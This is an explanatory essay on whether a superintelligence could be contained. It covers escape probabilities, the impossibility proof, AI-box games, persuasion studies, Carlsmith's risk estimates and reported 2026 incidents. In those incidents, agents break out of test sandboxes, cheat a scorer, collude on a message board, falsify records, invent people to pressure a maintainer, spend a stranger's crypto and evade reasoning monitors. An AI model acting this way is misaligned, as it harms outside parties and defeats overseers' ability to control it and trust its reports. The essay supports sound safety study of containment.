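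In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined several methods of controlling an oracle. They studied this limited kind of AI because making a superintelligence safe in general had proved considerably harder than expected. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. In his 2014 book, Bostrom describes capability control, which includes boxing, as a temporary and auxiliary measure at best.

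A closed system is "auxiliary" in that it can add to the safety that good motives provide but cannot permanently replace them. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that an AI has dangerous motives, and a 5 per cent chance that an AI with such motives would escape from its closed system. The closed system then reduces the risk from 20 per cent to 1 per cent (0.2 × 0.05). But if the AI stays there long enough for the chance of escape to approach 100 per cent, the risk rises back towards 20 per cent, and only better motives can reduce it.

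### Whether it will get out "sooner or later"

Both this reasoning and Bostrom's prediction that "sooner or later, it will out" assume that the cumulative chance of escape keeps growing with time. If the chance of escape is p in every year, the chance of at least one escape in t years is 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ. Over 50 years, a yearly chance of 1 per cent gives 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent, and a yearly chance of 10 per cent gives over 99 per cent.

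| Yearly chance of escape | Within 5 years | Within 50 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% every year | 0.5% | 5% | certain |
| 1% every year | 5% | 39% | certain |
| 10% every year | 41% | over 99% | certain |
| 10% at first, halving every year | 18% | 19% | 19% |
| 1% at first, doubling every year | 28% | certain | certain |

If the chance of escape is the same every year, however small, escape is eventually certain, but it may take thousands of years. If a small chance halves every year, escape never becomes likely, because nearly all of the risk comes in the first few years. Bostrom's prediction is therefore true only if the yearly chance does not fall too fast.

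The chance of escape might fall over time, as engineers repaired the flaws they found and learned from each failed attempt where to look. But it might also rise, because the AI could become more capable, its keepers could grow careless after years without trouble, and their employers could connect the AI to more systems because it was useful. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger, because there has never been a superintelligence to contain.

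Bostrom's prediction is more plausible if it is about closed systems in general. If 100 laboratories each had one, and each system had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of escape every year, the chance of at least one escape would be about 10 per cent in the first year and over 99 per cent within 50 years.

Bostrom's weaker claim, that we should not be confident of holding a superintelligence, does not depend on any of these assumptions. Even the 5 per cent in the top row of the table would be an appalling risk if an escape could end humanity, and no one could show that the true figure is that low.

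### The proof that containment is impossible

Alfonseca and colleagues go further than Bostrom, arguing that total containment is impossible in principle because of a limit on what computers can calculate. Their argument starts from the halting problem, the task of working out whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no single procedure can do this correctly for every program and every input.

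No procedure can determine, for every program, whether running it would harm people. If one could, it would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For any program T, we could write a second program that runs T in isolation, so that T itself cannot hurt anyone, and then does something harmful if T stops. The second program would be harmful only if T stops, so checking it for harm would show whether T stops.

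For example, a program might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two prime numbers, and launch a missile if it found one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so a checker would in effect have to prove the conjecture to classify this program as safe. A perfect checker would have to settle every question of this kind.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply the result to AI by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case.

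*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Nor can any procedure judge every possible program, but developers need to judge only the one they have built. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops, for example, is perfectly predictable.

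Alfonseca and colleagues' own example of a hard case now illustrates this reply well. A busy beaver is a simple program that writes as many symbols as possible for its size before it stops. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. In an earlier version of the paper, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) noted that about 40 programs of one small size were still unresolved, so nobody knew whether the record-holder was a busy beaver. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining cases and proved that it was, even though the general problem remains unsolvable.

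CSER also disputes the assumption that a superintelligence must be able to run any program. Developers could design it without that ability, and the problems people want solved are not arbitrary ones. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber can in effect carry out any computation. If that ability made something impossible to contain, prisons could not hold people who have it. Guards do not have to predict every escape plan a prisoner might think of, because the walls would stop most of them.

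Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy blocks its actions when there is reason to predict harm and allows them otherwise. The proof rules out a strategy that always does both, but a strategy that blocked everything would never let a harmful action through. Neither would one that allowed only actions it could prove safe, though it would also block many harmless ones. The result therefore makes the trade-off between security and usefulness precise, but it does not show that any particular system would escape.

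It also concerns the AI's program, whereas engineers might prefer to prove things about the closed system around it. That system would be a far simpler program, and they could write it to be easy to check. CSER mentions that researchers have already proved an operating system was correctly implemented. Such proofs can meet the first of Bostrom's requirements, but they don't account for gullible employees, and they cover the hardware only as its designers describe it.

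Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods might work, and that the best practical outcome is an error rate as small as we like but never zero. The risk then depends on how small the error is and how long the AI has to find it, much as in the table of escape chances. In the 2016 version, they observe that people trust their phones without proof that opening an app will not start a nuclear war, but say it is "not obvious" that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. They are right to be cautious, because a hostile superintelligence would look for the one sequence of events that would cause a disaster, which an app does not do. CSER agrees that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

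### Whether people are the weak point

Even if the software were provably correct, somebody would have to talk to the AI. In 2002 Yudkowsky tried to show that talking would be enough for the AI to get out. People kept telling him that they could refuse to release it, so he offered to play the AI in a private text conversation of at least two hours, while the doubter played a gatekeeper with the power to let it out. If the gatekeeper held out, Yudkowsky would pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. He won both, and later played three more games for much higher stakes, winning the first and losing the other two.

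The players agreed never to reveal what they had said, because Yudkowsky thought readers of a transcript would say they would not have fallen for it. The secrecy also means that nobody can tell whether the winning arguments would work on a real gatekeeper. Under the rules he wrote after the second game, the gatekeeper had to keep talking, could not consult friends, and had to accept the AI player's account of any test. If the AI player claimed to have supplied a cure for cancer, the gatekeeper had to treat the cure as real, whereas a real gatekeeper could have it tested or leave the conversation.

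*AI Box Experiment Update #3*, by a player who writes as Tuxedage, reports three wins and three losses. Tuxedage expected to win the two games that the update describes, putting the chances at 90 and 85 per cent, but lost both. The gatekeepers had put the chance of an AI victory at 2 per cent and below 1 per cent, but both said afterwards that they had come close to giving in. One of them had insisted on deciding the facts of the imaginary world himself, so that the AI player could not invent convenient ones. Afterwards, Tuxedage was unsure whether the earlier wins were due to skill or luck.

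Together the two players won six games out of eleven, but this is not an estimate of how often an AI would succeed, because the players were unusually good at the game, their opponents were volunteers who found the subject fascinating, and releasing an imaginary AI harms nobody. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Still, even one win refutes the narrow claim that someone is safe if they have firmly decided to refuse and cannot imagine an argument that would change their mind.

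*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence on AI persuasion. It analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, an AI or a person tried to increase someone's agreement with a British policy proposal, measured from 0 to 100. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

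Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human persuader. When people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, the AI also raised donations by 21 pence on average, while canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for the same charity raised them by 7 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues then looked at where the AI's advantage came from. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours training against it. Its advantage seems to have come from the number of factual claims it could make, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

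This suggests that a closed system could remove much of the AI's advantage by limiting the length and speed of its messages. The AI would still have some influence, since the slowed-down AI was as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world. A superintelligence might also have advantages that these models lacked, such as a much better understanding of the person it was talking to.

Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That would be reassuring about elections, but less so about containment, because a gatekeeper who is persuaded only briefly could still let the AI out.

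Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a subtler approach in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some of the chatbots quietly argued against their user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved those users' opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or roughly 1 percentage point of support. A single openly persuasive conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

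The covert arguments failed partly because there were few opportunities to make them. Four in ten people never encountered one, even after the researchers added features to the platform that encouraged talk about the economy. But even among people who did encounter them, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. Users were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

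These results count against the idea that an AI could easily change its keepers' minds by slipping hints into its ordinary work. Velez and colleagues add that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it. The keepers of a closed system could check every message for it. However, the researchers had told the chatbot to be restrained and mention the subject only in passing, whereas an AI with its own plan could choose when to attempt persuasion and whom to target.

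Neither experiment much resembled guarding a dangerous AI. The participants had no duty to resist, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments nobody told them whether they were talking to a machine. A trained guard who expected manipulation would presumably be harder to persuade. But both studies measured average effects, and an AI trying to get out might need to persuade only the most gullible member of staff.

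How much that matters depends on who has the power to open the system. If an AI has a 5 per cent chance of persuading any given guard, and any one of ten guards can let it out, its chance of success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If two particular guards have to agree, and their decisions are independent, the chance is 0.05², or 0.25 per cent. The real figure would be higher, because an argument that worked on one guard might well work on the other, but dividing authority sensibly could still achieve more than choosing stubborn guards. Yudkowsky's rules gave one gatekeeper full power over the decision, though he suggested committees for future games.

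### The case for containment

Most of Bostrom's argument is about holding a superintelligence forever, so defenders of closed systems can accept nearly everything he says and still think such systems are worth building. If developers needed to hold the AI for only two years, a yearly escape chance of 1 per cent would mean a total risk of about 2 per cent. They could use the time to study the AI's motives, and release it only if they were satisfied.

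At the end of the two years, someone has to decide whether the AI is safe, and an AI planning a treacherous turn would behave perfectly until then. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Yampolskiy's view that an AI should never leave its box "regardless of circumstances", which would make a temporary measure permanent. Containment helps only if people can learn more about the AI's motives than its behaviour reveals, for instance from its internal activity. It also gives them less time if a rival is about to release a similar system without such precautions.

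Containment is easier to defend for AI systems below superintelligence. Bostrom's comparison with "merely human hackers" supports his case only if the AI is at least as good at hacking as they are, and a less capable AI might be no more able to escape than ordinary software. Developers could use such AIs to help work out how to give a more powerful one the right values. They would need to know roughly how capable each AI is and to build its closed environment properly. They have not always managed the latter, since in 2026 some AI agents reached systems outside their closed test environments.

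A closed system can affect what an AI does even if escape is possible. An AI that would attack only if its chance of winning was above 94 per cent would cooperate if a closed system reduced that chance to 50 per cent, even if it had every reason to want to be free. This deterrence works only while the AI has something to lose. An AI that expected its developers to delete it anyway would try to escape at almost any odds, so developers who rely on deterrence need to make cooperation worthwhile for the AI.

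Perhaps the most serious practical objection is that developers may not want to use closed systems. As Hackenburg and colleagues note, hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and companies increasingly sell AI agents that act on the internet. An isolated oracle that answered a few carefully chosen questions would be safer than these products but would earn far less money.

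## AI agents that left closed test environments in 2026

Developers who use closed systems have not always kept them closed. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents had attacked outside computers during tests of their hacking ability. None of the agents was superintelligent, but the cases provide evidence on questions that Bostrom could discuss only hypothetically.

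Most of the tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which an agent has to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. These agents therefore had instructions to attack something, unlike agents that book flights or write reports. Testers also usually switch off the filters that stop public versions of a model from helping with cyberattacks, so that they can measure the model's full abilities.

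### A barrier that the agents defeated

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the models on ExploitGym, a very difficult set of 898 hacking tasks. The test environment gave agents no direct internet access, and OpenAI intended agents on different tasks to work separately. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the surrounding software and got past both restrictions.

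According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

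METR and Redwood Research independently investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Within four hours they had found a way to work out the flag for any task without doing the task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the automatic scorer would reject a flag obtained by cheating. Their most common reason for the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating in this way, so the attack gained them nothing.

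OpenAI blames four tendencies: cheating to earn reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. The tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

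The company also admits its own failures. Staff noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the warning did not reach the people who handled a related security problem in July. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning but was not running them on this test. It estimates that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

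### Barriers that people left open

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, all in tests built by Irregular, an outside security company. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

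In its September assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, which its first search had missed:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional target that shared its name with a real company. In four runs it attacked the real company, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic considers this the most serious harm in its July findings.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems ran the code before the library removed it about an hour later. The model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
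- An internal research model lost its target when the test machine automatically shut down. It searched elsewhere, broke into systems that had nothing to do with the test, and stopped when it recognised a real company.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after it had been unable to abandon its task.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The ratio of incidents to transcripts does not measure how often agents misbehave when they have the chance, because about 98 per cent of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access.

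OpenAI's models did something similar in Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of them attacked a real website with the same name as its fictional target, again because a mistake had left the test connected to the internet.

In the UK test, by contrast, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* stresses that no agent escaped its secure environment. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took such actions in about a fifth of its 43 runs.

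In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, and when somebody challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that several attempts failed only because people were vigilant.

In the Hugging Face case, the agents broke through a barrier, while in the others people had left access open by mistake or on purpose. AFP's *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026) mentions an earlier case in which a model may also have broken through a barrier. In April, a Mythos model that was supposed to be isolated emailed the head of model safety at Anthropic to tell him that it was browsing the internet.

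### Incidents that came to light late

OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki for software developers earlier in the year. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts on the site, which had received roughly 20 edits in the previous decade. Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that the agents used it as a message board and that OpenAI knew about this for weeks without saying so. After the researchers published their findings in September, OpenAI promised rules for disclosing such behaviour.

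By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most dated from May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, an agent got around a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, an agent in a test paid for something from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet, having reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned". In the most recent case, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

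AISI stopped its tests within about an hour of noticing something wrong, but such late discoveries show that people may not realise in time that they need to switch off a misbehaving system.

### Whether the agents wanted to be free

None of the three organisations concluded that its agents had wanted freedom for its own sake. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, AISI says its agents acted to solve the challenge, and OpenAI described its models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. According to Greenblatt, the group of OpenAI agents recruited "sacrificial" members to end their own runs early and submit their work, because this would reveal how the scorer behaved. This suggests that those agents did not put their own survival first.

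In the AFP article, Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research, thinks the model escaped before it had any plan for using the internet. He thinks models will seek freedom because it lets them pursue their goals more effectively. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis follows the same reasoning and does not assume that AI systems value freedom for its own sake.

The later evidence partly supports Bostrom's thesis. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access, information and login details that might be useful to the group. Among the 2026 cases, this behaviour is the closest match to his thesis. But the agents needed these things mainly to cheat on a test, and they showed no interest in keeping them afterwards.

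Sometimes an agent went too far because it had no acceptable way to stop. Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run with one change to the instructions, which let the model end a broken task without penalty. In every replay, the model gave up within four steps of discovering that its target was gone. A model that was trying to escape would presumably not have stopped so readily.

### What the agents believed

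In July, Anthropic thought its models had made an understandable mistake, because they had been told that everything was simulated and their written reasoning was usually consistent with this. In September the company withdrew this explanation, admitting that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning, because the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, because they kept trying to finish the task even when this could cause harm.

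The evidence of bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Early in its run, it reasoned that publishing its code on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet it could see was fake, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the information the model had received, one piece at a time, and the copies judged that 79 per cent of it probably came from real systems. During the run, the original model had clearly recognised evidence of the real internet in about 1 per cent of its steps.

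Anthropic also replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still acted outside the test in about 45 per cent, so its stated belief evidently had little influence on its actions. When a message stated outright that the model had reached a live computer on the public internet, it never published the code by the original route, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

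A clear reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays if it came immediately before the model's next step, but in only 40 per cent if it came three steps earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model carried on partly because it had already started.

The internal research model ran a long series of checks on whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica. In July, Anthropic took some comfort from the model having stopped once it recognised a real company. But when Anthropic replayed the end of the run, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If every further ten actions gave it the same independent chance of stopping, it would have had about a 43 per cent chance of stopping within 100 actions. If the chances were not independent, it might have continued indefinitely.

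Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It correctly identified its target as a real company but treated attacking it as part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it to do so.

OpenAI's agents have less of an excuse, because many of them knew that Hugging Face was a real company outside the test. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Others refused to take part because they thought the attack was unethical. AISI's evidence from the UK test is mixed, and it cannot yet say when Mythos 5 understood that it was dealing with real people.

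### Disobedient models or badly built tests

Ladish told AFP that OpenAI's models "understood that OpenAI did not want them to break out" and did it anyway. He concludes that nobody knows how to control such models reliably. The agents' own doubts are good evidence for his reading, as are the refusals, which show that at least some copies could work out what OpenAI would want. But he describes the models as if they had one mind. About 1,200 agents took part, and they disagreed, misled one another and sometimes mistook a message from another agent for permission.

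Others put more of the blame on the tests. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar, who works for the security company Sophos, describes the OpenAI case as more about containment than about an attacker. He argues that long-established security practices would still decide the outcome. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told AFP that developers should treat test environments like laboratories that handle dangerous viruses.

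The tests had many faults. Anthropic's instructions did not specify which systems were off limits, some of the tasks had no known solution, and the testers had switched off the usual safeguards. OpenAI later found that running its models with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. This suggests that the agents' behaviour depended heavily on conditions that ordinary users never encounter.

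In some of AISI's runs, Mythos 5 broke the rules despite having the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly, so bad tests do not explain all such behaviour. Similar behaviour also occurs outside tests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, and METR believes most of them happened during real use.

The two readings mostly explain different things. Faulty tests explain how the agents could reach outsiders, and the models' tendencies explain why they attacked them. Anthropic accepts both readings. It believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents, but it also says that Claude should behave well when other protections fail. Ladish's reading fits the Hugging Face attack best. The attack on a website by OpenAI's model in Irregular's test looks much more like an accident. The Mythos 5 case falls in between, because the model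 had a false belief but went to some trouble to keep it.

### How much the cases show about superintelligence

The Hugging Face attack supports Bostrom's weaker claim that people should not be confident that a closed system would hold a superintelligence. OpenAI had tested its environment, yet agents far below superintelligence found flaws that the company had missed. The attack does not show that every closed system would fail, because OpenAI's environment still had a limited connection to other systems. Gang Wang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suggested to AFP that testers could cut the internet connection entirely. Nobody in these cases tested an AI on a computer with no connection.

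The misconfigured tests show that the people responsible for containing an AI can make mistakes, though they provide no evidence about an AI's ability to break out. Bostrom worried that a superintelligence would trick employees into helping it, but Claude did not have to trick anybody because the test environments were already open. Irregular's tests had gone wrong as early as January, and neither company noticed until July. An estimate of the risk of escape has to include such mistakes, which an AI can benefit from without being clever.

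Anthropic also found a weakness in using one AI to watch another. A monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated and the actions harmless. Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to hide anything. A superintelligence that did want to mislead its monitors could presumably do so more effectively.

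These cases offer much less support for the idea of a treacherous turn. OpenAI's agents were not patient, and their activity was heavy enough to knock out one of the company's internal services in early July. They did practise falsifying the records of their own actions, and did so in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR and Redwood studied. But those were obvious trial runs aimed at the automatic scorer, and Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people, although the same techniques would be just as useful to an agent that did.

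The cases also do not show that more advanced models must behave worse. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right this time, Anthropic is cautious about assuming that they would show the same restraint on the real internet.

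## How the argument as a whole has been judged

Bostrom's conclusion depends on all his premises being true, so it can be unlikely even if each premise is likely. If each of six premises has an 80 per cent chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all six are true is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. At 95 per cent each, it is about 74 per cent. Small disagreements about each premise can therefore add up to a large disagreement about the conclusion.

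### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave a probability to each step of his version of the argument, which leaves out some of the most disputed parts of Bostrom's. It does not require a fast takeoff, a single dominant machine or an AI that maximises expected utility, and a takeover by many systems together would count. It concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion.

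Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, responded with his own rough figures in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* Each figure below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build such systems and afford to | 65% | 85% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 100% |
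| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

Carlsmith is most doubtful about the third and fifth premises. On the third, he thinks that training strongly against power-seeking might do a lot to prevent it, and that tests would expose many problems before release. On the fifth, he points out that a trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and that damage on this scale is far from the end of human control. If Carlsmith used Soares's figures for these two premises and kept his own for the rest, his overall estimate would rise from 5 to 27 per cent.

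He asks readers not to rely heavily on the numbers. When he tried low and high guesses for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and by May 2022 he had raised his own estimate to more than 10 per cent.

The first two premises look much more likely to be true now than they did in 2021. AI has out-argued champion debaters, and companies sell agents that plan and act. If both premises are true, multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the other four gives about 10 per cent, the estimate that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini set out to reduce. But some of Carlsmith's optimism about the third premise came from having 50 years to work on the problem, so if such systems arrived early, that would be a reason to raise that probability too.

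Critics reject different premises of the argument. Thorstad notes that some doubt people could build such systems by 2070, while others deny that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe, perhaps because our successors would be wiser and more numerous.

### Whether multiplying the premises is misleading

Soares accuses Carlsmith of the "multi-stage fallacy". People who want to seem reasonable tend to give each uncertain step a middling probability. At 50 per cent each, six steps give 1.6 per cent and three steps give 12.5 per cent, whatever the argument is about. Soares's own total was 77 per cent with a three-step version and 69 per cent with all six steps. Carlsmith's was about 5 per cent both ways, but he had deliberately made his figures consistent, so the match is not an independent check.

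Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so multiplying them does not require the premises to be independent. The difficulty is judging how much the truth of one premise should change our confidence in the next.

Suppose we are equally likely to live in a careless world, where each of four premises has a 90 per cent chance of being true, or a careful world, where each has a 10 per cent chance. If we don't know which world we live in, the chance that all four premises are true is about 33 per cent. The first premise has a 50 per cent chance, but each premise that turns out to be true is evidence that we live in the careless world. If the earlier premises are true, the second therefore has an 82 per cent chance and the last two about 90 per cent each. Giving all four premises 50 per cent and multiplying would ignore this evidence and produce a figure of about 6 per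 cent.

Carlsmith agrees that a fast takeoff or widespread incompetence could connect the premises in this way, but he sees little connection between how hard it is to make AI safe and how soon AI arrives. He adds that some claims really do have several parts, and that we should be very sceptical of, for example, a prediction that somebody will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be hit by lightning while a shark is eating them.

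Soares also applied the method to humanity's chance of survival. In his example, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and AI researchers approach safety seriously and competently. Probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent would give a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. Soares chose these figures as an illustration, not as his own estimates. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without meeting all three conditions.

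A similar reply applies to Carlsmith's chain, since a disaster might happen even if not all six premises hold. Somebody could release a dangerous system by accident or build one out of curiosity. Carlsmith therefore treats 5 per cent as a lower bound, but he would add only a percentage point or two for such cases. Soares thinks the method has lowered the estimate by much more than that.

Carlsmith's figure also excludes disasters that people cause by misusing AI. Swoboda and colleagues mention a drug-design system that researchers easily repurposed to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. Such misuse is a serious danger, but it does not support Bostrom's argument, because the harmful goals belong to the users.

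*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a different complaint about the framing, which is that Carlsmith estimates the chance of a catastrophe rather than the chance that humanity reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The two questions can have very different answers, since people could reach 2070 unharmed and still be in danger.

### The checkpoint objection

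If the disaster requires every step to happen, people can prevent it by stopping any one of them. Swoboda and colleagues set out this objection formally. They list five checkpoints at which humanity could step in:

- deciding whether to build a superintelligence at all;
- deciding whether to give up control of the resources it needs;
- deciding whether to automate the whole economy;
- deciding whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction;
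- switching it off if it becomes a threat.

The psychologist Steven Pinker relies on the first, and his advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one". The neuroscientist Blake Richards and his co-authors rely more on the second and third. They argue that until machines could run the economy alone, an AI would have to keep people alive to supply its electricity and chips, much as we need plants to supply our oxygen. Eric Schmidt, then a senior executive at Google's parent company, suggested in 2016 that people would notice the danger and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of an existential risk, although he was mainly worried about malicious users.

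If humanity had an independent 50 per cent chance of stopping at each of five checkpoints, it would have a 97 per cent chance of stopping somewhere. But these chances are probably not independent. A society that ignored the first checkpoint because companies were competing would have the same reason to ignore the next.

Swoboda and colleagues consider the last four checkpoints unconvincing because they come after the superintelligence exists. By then it could earn money on the financial markets, hack into military networks and store copies of itself in many places. They find the first checkpoint more promising, but it works only if people can recognise a dangerous system before they build it and can agree not to. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, where one of the paper's authors works, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, but no leading laboratory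 joined.

Their case against the later checkpoints assumes that the superintelligence arrives before people have faced any of these choices. If progress is gradual, people will face them first with weaker systems, which are much less able to get round a refusal. OpenAI's pause in its largest planned training run was a checkpoint of this kind, though it came only after the attack on Hugging Face.

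Soares doubts that more serious warnings will come in time. He thinks very few AI systems would be capable of doing a trillion dollars' worth of damage but incapable of killing everyone. He also expects people to waste any warning they get. He predicted that governments would fail to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, even after Covid-19 did about $10 trillion of damage. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling but pointed to the strong public reaction to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people, he would expect research bans and intense international cooperation.

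### The early reception of Bostrom's book

Some of today's disagreements go back to the publication of *Superintelligence* in 2014. Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended the book. Khatchadourian (2015), in his New Yorker profile of Bostrom, *The Doomsday Invention*, found that people who dismissed the danger tended to work in AI. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called the fear a "Frankenstein complex", and the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum thought AI was "eons away". But Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, was one of Bostrom's strongest supporters in the field.

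Much of the dispute was about timing. Etzioni said nobody responsible would expect anything remotely like AI within five to ten years. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an MIT researcher, predicted that machines would need at least another twenty years of research to describe the content of a picture. A month later, Google announced a system that could write captions for pictures. Such mistakes weaken the objection that it was too early to worry, but they do not show that Bostrom was right about the danger.

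*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review for the journal *Futures*, was more balanced. Brundage thought Bostrom had demolished the "null hypothesis" that people could safely ignore the risks of superintelligence. He complained that newspaper articles often tried to refute Bostrom by listing the weaknesses of current AI, when Bostrom's point was that safety research might take decades, so it should start early.

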